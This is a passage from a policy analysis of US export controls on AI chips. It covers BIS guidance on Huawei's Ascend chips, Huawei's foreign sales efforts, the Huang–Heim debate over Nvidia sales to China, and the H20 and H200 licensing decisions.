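If BIS applied its guidance literally, it could act against many companies in China, because the guidance makes no exception for use there. Alibaba and ByteDance have bought the 950PR, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The guidance seems mainly to deter companies outside China.

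Limited staff may be one reason for the lack of cases. At a House hearing in July 2026, Kessler called his enforcement unit "overburdened" and asked for money to hire more than 300 officers, according to the political news service Legis1.

The trade truce with China may also discourage enforcement. By the time of the hearing, BIS had frozen new additions to the Entity List for eight months. As part of the truce, the United States had also suspended, until 9 November 2026, a rule that extended the list to affiliates of listed companies. Legis1 doesn't report any suspension of the GP10 guidance, but BIS is unlikely to want a test case against Huawei's customers when it has stopped blacklisting companies for the sake of the truce.

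BIS tightened controls in November despite the truce, issuing a new rule in the week President Trump was due to visit China, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for US-headquartered companies. BIS said it chose these countries because it was concerned about chips being diverted.

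The rule may also affect Ascend chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS did not change GP10 and kept the worldwide scope of the foreign-product rule for advanced chips. If BIS is right that Ascend chips fall under US rules, shipping them to a Malaysian buyer now seems to need a separate US licence, whether or not their production broke those rules.

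### Sales outside China

Huawei has been trying to sell Ascend chips abroad since at least 2025:

- **Gulf and Southeast Asia, 2025.** Huawei offered buyers a couple of thousand chips. They were its second-best model, because it was making too few 910Cs, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*.
- **Latin America, June 2026.** The regional head of Huawei's cloud business told Patrick that the company was studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips there. He gave no timeline and said the 950 family was still at an early stage in China.
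- **Egypt, August 2026.** Huawei bid to build government data centres with 2,008 chips. Of these, 1,408 would be from the 950 series, and the other 600 either the same or older 910Bs. The US State Department tried to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.
- **Malaysia, September 2026.** The government was leaning towards Huawei for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to Bloomberg's report, carried as Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). The chip was the 910C, and Malaysia had signed nothing, Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, notes.
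- **Cloud customers, November 2026.** Huawei began selling access to Ascend 950 clusters to customers outside China on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

GP10 covers "use", but it isn't clear whether a customer of the cloud service, who rents time on a chip that Huawei owns and runs, is using it in the legal sense. BIS doesn't address this in the guidance.

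Nobody had confirmed a completed export of Ascend chips by late August 2026, and no signed contract appears to have followed in Malaysia. There were no confirmed exports before the May 2025 guidance either, so there is no known drop in exports to attribute to it.

Short supply explains the record about as well. Kessler himself expected most of Huawei's 2025 output to stay in China, and The Straits Times reports that Huawei still couldn't meet demand at home in September 2026. Every chip it exports is one a Chinese customer would have bought. But shortage can't be the whole explanation, because Huawei could fill an order as small as Egypt's if it wanted a foreign showcase. That order is only about 0.13% of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2026. Weak demand probably matters too, because most buyers outside China have been able to get faster chips from Nvidia.

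The known details of the two government deals suggest that the guidance doesn't strongly deter states. Malaysia was considering one of the models that BIS had named, and in Egypt the State Department reportedly responded with a competing offer. Private companies that depend on American suppliers and banks have more to lose, and the guidance may well have deterred some of them. But with so few chips on offer, sales abroad would probably have been very low even without the guidance.

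## What the output figures can settle about export policy

Foreign sales are a side issue in the dispute between Huang and Heim. They disagree mainly about China, where Nvidia used to have almost no competition.

### Huang's argument

In April 2025 Huang called Huawei "one of the most formidable technology companies in the world", according to Axios. A month later he called the controls "a failure" and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a ‘failure’* (2025) reports his view that the controls had taken customers from Nvidia and given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster.

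Huang kept making this argument as Nvidia's position worsened. In April 2026 he called conceding the market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In May he told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a financial reason to oppose the controls whatever their effect on Huawei, though that doesn't make him wrong. *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'* (Lim, 2025) reports that he expected the Chinese AI market to be worth about $50 billion within two or three years. *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the H20 restriction led to a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and cost Nvidia another $2.5 billion in sales in a single quarter.

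The timing of the fall in market share complicates Huang's case. The United States restricted the H20 only in April 2025, a month before he gave the 50% figure, so nearly all of the fall happened while Nvidia could still sell weakened chips in China. Huang can blame the 2022 and 2023 limits, which kept Nvidia's better chips out of China. But Phillips-Robins (2025) points out in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, that China's drive to replace foreign technology long predates the US limits on AI chips. Huawei also had millions of TSMC dies, without which it would have had far fewer chips to offer Nvidia's customers.

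### Judging whole systems

Huawei makes up for its slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 910Cs and competes with Nvidia's NVL72, which joins 72 of the newer Blackwell chips. CloudMatrix is faster, but it uses more than five times as many chips and about four times as much power.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy institute, argues in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* that critics of Huawei pay too much attention to single chips, and that the company competes through networking, optics and software. It cites the planned Atlas 950, which links 8,192 chips and should have 6.7 times the processing power of Nvidia's NVL144. However, the 144 in Nvidia's name counts dies, and the system has only 72 chip packages, so the Atlas 950 would use more than a hundred times as many.

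Power consumption is a smaller drawback in China than in the United States. The House Select Committee on China quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that China has no power constraints, "just silicon constraints". But linking chips together does not relieve a shortage of them. McGuire calculated that even with very high production, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its own systems. Huawei also plans a cluster of more than 500,000 chips, which would use nearly half of the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.

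Huawei said in September 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,000 of its smaller systems, which are based on the 910C, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* by the Chinese business outlet 金角财经 (2026). If these systems are all full-size, they contain at least 384,000 chips, which fits the higher estimates of Huawei's output better than the lower ones.

### Heim's argument

In his RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year despite the controls, because a country with few chips can still devote enough of them to one important project. But he expected the chip shortage to mean that China would have fewer leading AI companies, run fewer experiments, serve fewer users and have few chips to export. He compared AI systems to employees, since a country with ten times the computing power can put ten times as many to work.

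The size of the American lead depends on what one counts. Heim writes of a roughly tenfold advantage, but the chart in his commentary shows the United States with 77% of computing capacity and China with 12%, a lead closer to sixfold. ITIF gives the United States 44% and China about a quarter, apparently for data centres in general.

Chinese companies can also use chips that are neither Huawei's nor in China. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. One export lawyer thinks the training may have happened in foreign data centres. Huawei's output is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power Chinese developers have, although it indicates how much they would have if the United States cut off every other source.

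In August 2025 Heim applied his argument to the H20. TBPN Digest's *Lennart Heim on the Nvidia-Huawei gap* (2025) summarizes an interview in which he compared 200,000 Ascend chips that year with the 700,000 to 1 million H20s that Nvidia was trying to ship to China. He reportedly also said that 200,000 chips might be enough to start a software ecosystem and that banning the H20 would push more developers onto Huawei's platform, which concedes a good part of Huang's case.

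### What is left if Huawei made 800,000 chips

Heim's figure of 200,000 matches the ceiling Kessler gave Congress in June. If Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, as later estimates suggest, the gap in units nearly closes.

Counting units was misleading anyway, because Nvidia had weakened the H20 so much. According to McGuire, the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, and the H200's arithmetic speed is about the same as an H100's. This allows a rough conversion:

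| Chips for China in 2025 | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ascends, Heim's reported figure | 200,000 | 160,000 if all were 910Cs |
| Ascends, SemiAnalysis's estimate | 805,000 | About 580,000 |
| H20s that Nvidia hoped to ship | 700,000–1 million | At most 120,000–170,000 |

Even with Heim's number for Huawei, the two supplies were about equal in arithmetic speed. With SemiAnalysis's number, Huawei's was more than three times as large. The conversion understates the H20's usefulness for decode, since the chip has fast memory and is much better at decode than its arithmetic speed suggests. Still, Huawei's 2025 output hardly seems trivial next to the H20s.

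Heim's broader argument is better supported. McGuire found that if Huawei made 800,000 910Cs in 2025, they would have only about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year. Huawei also made its 2025 chips largely from foreign parts, so a high total partly reflects how badly the controls on those parts had failed, which Heim had been complaining about since the spring. It doesn't show that restricting Nvidia's sales had enabled Huawei to make more chips.

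### The H20 and H200 decisions

US policy has followed neither man consistently. The government reversed its H20 restriction in August 2025. According to ITIF, China banned its companies from buying Nvidia products in September. On 8 December President Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with the US government taking 25%.

Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, says officials considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to flooding the market to "overwhelm" Huawei. They reportedly chose a middle course because they believed that CloudMatrix performed as well as the NVL72 and that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026.

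The production estimate, read as a count of finished chips, was far higher than Huawei's memory supply allowed. The belief about CloudMatrix was reasonable for a single system, but one system is little evidence of how much computing power Huawei can supply in total. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, made this objection in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick four days after the announcement and asked for the analysis behind the decision.

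McGuire objected to how much computing power China might gain. By his estimate, three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029. Phillips-Robins was less alarmed, because the US government could still limit the number of chips through licences. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that China would buy more than two million chips in a year if it could. Sales on that scale would cut the American advantage in installed computing power from more than tenfold to somewhere between 1.2-fold and 5-fold. Sales of a couple of hundred thousand would leave most of the advantage in place, and many of those chips would only replace ones that Chinese companies would have smuggled or rented abroad.

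ITIF supported the sales but opposed the 25% charge, because it wanted American chips to win customers from Huawei and a charge makes that harder. It also argued that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip and that China already had more computing power than it needed. Huawei's persistent shortage makes a surplus hard to believe, at least for chips good enough to run advanced AI.

In January 2026 the United States began to review H200 applications case by case, but most of the chips didn't arrive. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Beijing had already switched to encouraging domestic chips by the time Trump agreed to the sales. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "very few shipments". *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came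 in August, and that each needed a Chinese import licence. The two companies had to keep most of their US-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside mainland China.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people as saying that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November without Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. In the previous quarter, H200 sales under the licences were less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue. Those sales total at most $3.3 billion, or about $5,500 for each chip in Hong Kong, far below any plausible price for an H200. Perhaps Nvidia hadn't yet booked most of the chips as sales, or the sources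 overstated the stockpile.

If the 600,000 figure is right, Beijing was holding back about two-thirds as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. China's refusal of H200s makes that explanation less convincing, unless Beijing wanted even better chips.

Nvidia then stopped shipping its US-approved AI chips to China. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned in November, announced the halt on 17 November without explaining it, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The new US rule on foreign data centres had come out the day before. But China was turning away most of the chips, so Nvidia had little business left to lose there.

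### Leading in sales while short of chips

Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu said in September 2026 that, based on the data Huawei could collect, Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China. He also said the company was far from meeting domestic demand and urged its suppliers to produce more, faster. 金角财经 notes that the published account of his remarks does not give a market share or a method.

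The sales claim is plausible if it covers only legal sales. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, several times what Nvidia reported from licensed sales to China in the two quarters to October. Smuggled chips would narrow the gap by an unknown amount. A Reuters review, *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026), found more than $3 billion of Chinese projects built around restricted Nvidia chips, though this total includes buildings, power systems and plans that may never go ahead.

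Xu's two statements are consistent, because a company can lead a market by selling everything it makes while its main rival is shut out. The price of a 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that by August the 910C had sold out and Chinese chips still couldn't fully replace H200s.

Huang's market-share figures are also weak evidence of Huawei's strength, because Nvidia's share falls when either government blocks its sales, even if Huawei makes no more chips than before.

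### Would Nvidia's sales slow Huawei down?

The best argument that selling Nvidia chips to China would slow Huawei is about software. Developers program Nvidia chips using its CUDA platform, while Huawei has its own, called CANN. Switching takes time and money, so a company that has moved to Huawei may not want to move back. That company's orders also give Huawei revenue, and its engineers find faults that Huawei can fix. Nvidia warned investors in August 2026 that its exclusion from China was helping competitors gain customers and developers. Under this argument, every H200 sold in China delays Huawei's software from becoming good enough to compete elsewhere.

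The main argument on the other side is that as long as chips are short and Huawei can sell every one it makes, an H200 mostly meets demand that Huawei would have left unmet. Competition might still hold down Ascend prices and leave Huawei with less to invest. But extra money is of limited help when Huawei's main problem is getting memory and export controls stop its suppliers from buying the best tools. Beijing can also protect Huawei's orders. Phillips-Robins reports that the Chinese government had signalled it would make customers keep using Huawei products and let foreign chips fill only the remaining gap.

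The record so far supports the second argument, though not decisively. Huawei shipped an estimated half a million Ascend chips in 2024, when Nvidia could sell H20s in China freely. Perhaps a better Nvidia chip would have taken more of Huawei's business. H200 sales could have tested this, but Beijing let in too few of the chips.

Higher output figures also weaken Huang's software argument for selling Nvidia chips. If 200,000 Ascends might be enough to start a software ecosystem, as Heim reportedly thought, Huawei passed that point long ago. DeepSeek has since released tools that let developers use the same programming interface on Nvidia and Huawei chips. These tools make it easier to leave CUDA, but they should also make it easier to return, so the loss of developers to Huawei may be less permanent than ITIF fears.

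Nvidia's sales would probably do little to slow Huawei while the shortage lasts. They could matter more once Huawei can make enough chips to compete for reluctant customers. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many developers would stay with Nvidia then, and output figures can't provide one.

### What the controls are for

People who agree on the output figures can still disagree about export policy because they have different goals. Heim and McGuire want to limit China's computing power. Huang and ITIF put more weight on keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

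The case for limiting China's access to computing power is that Chinese companies would benefit from it immediately and with fair certainty. They can use an H200 as soon as they install it, whereas any damage to Huawei would come later, if at all. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, according to McGuire. If Heim is right that computing power determines how much work AI can do across an economy, a few years of shortage could have lasting effects.

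The case for keeping China dependent on American chips rests on the likelihood that China will eventually make good chips of its own. If so, a shortage only delays China, while sales earn American companies money for research and give Washington something it can threaten to withhold. But Beijing understands this too. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

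The two aims also require different numbers of chips. The United States would have to sell China almost 900,000 H200s just to match the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output, which would double the computing power China gets from Huawei and Nvidia combined. Selling a couple of hundred thousand would erode the American lead much less, but most Chinese customers would still have to buy from other suppliers.

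Renting out Nvidia chips in foreign data centres partly gets around this. Chinese developers keep using CUDA, and the United States can cut off their access more easily than it can recover chips already in China. But renting still gives them computing power, which is why the November 2026 rule restricts it. Chinese companies that can neither import nor rent an H200 have a stronger reason to wait for Ascend chips.
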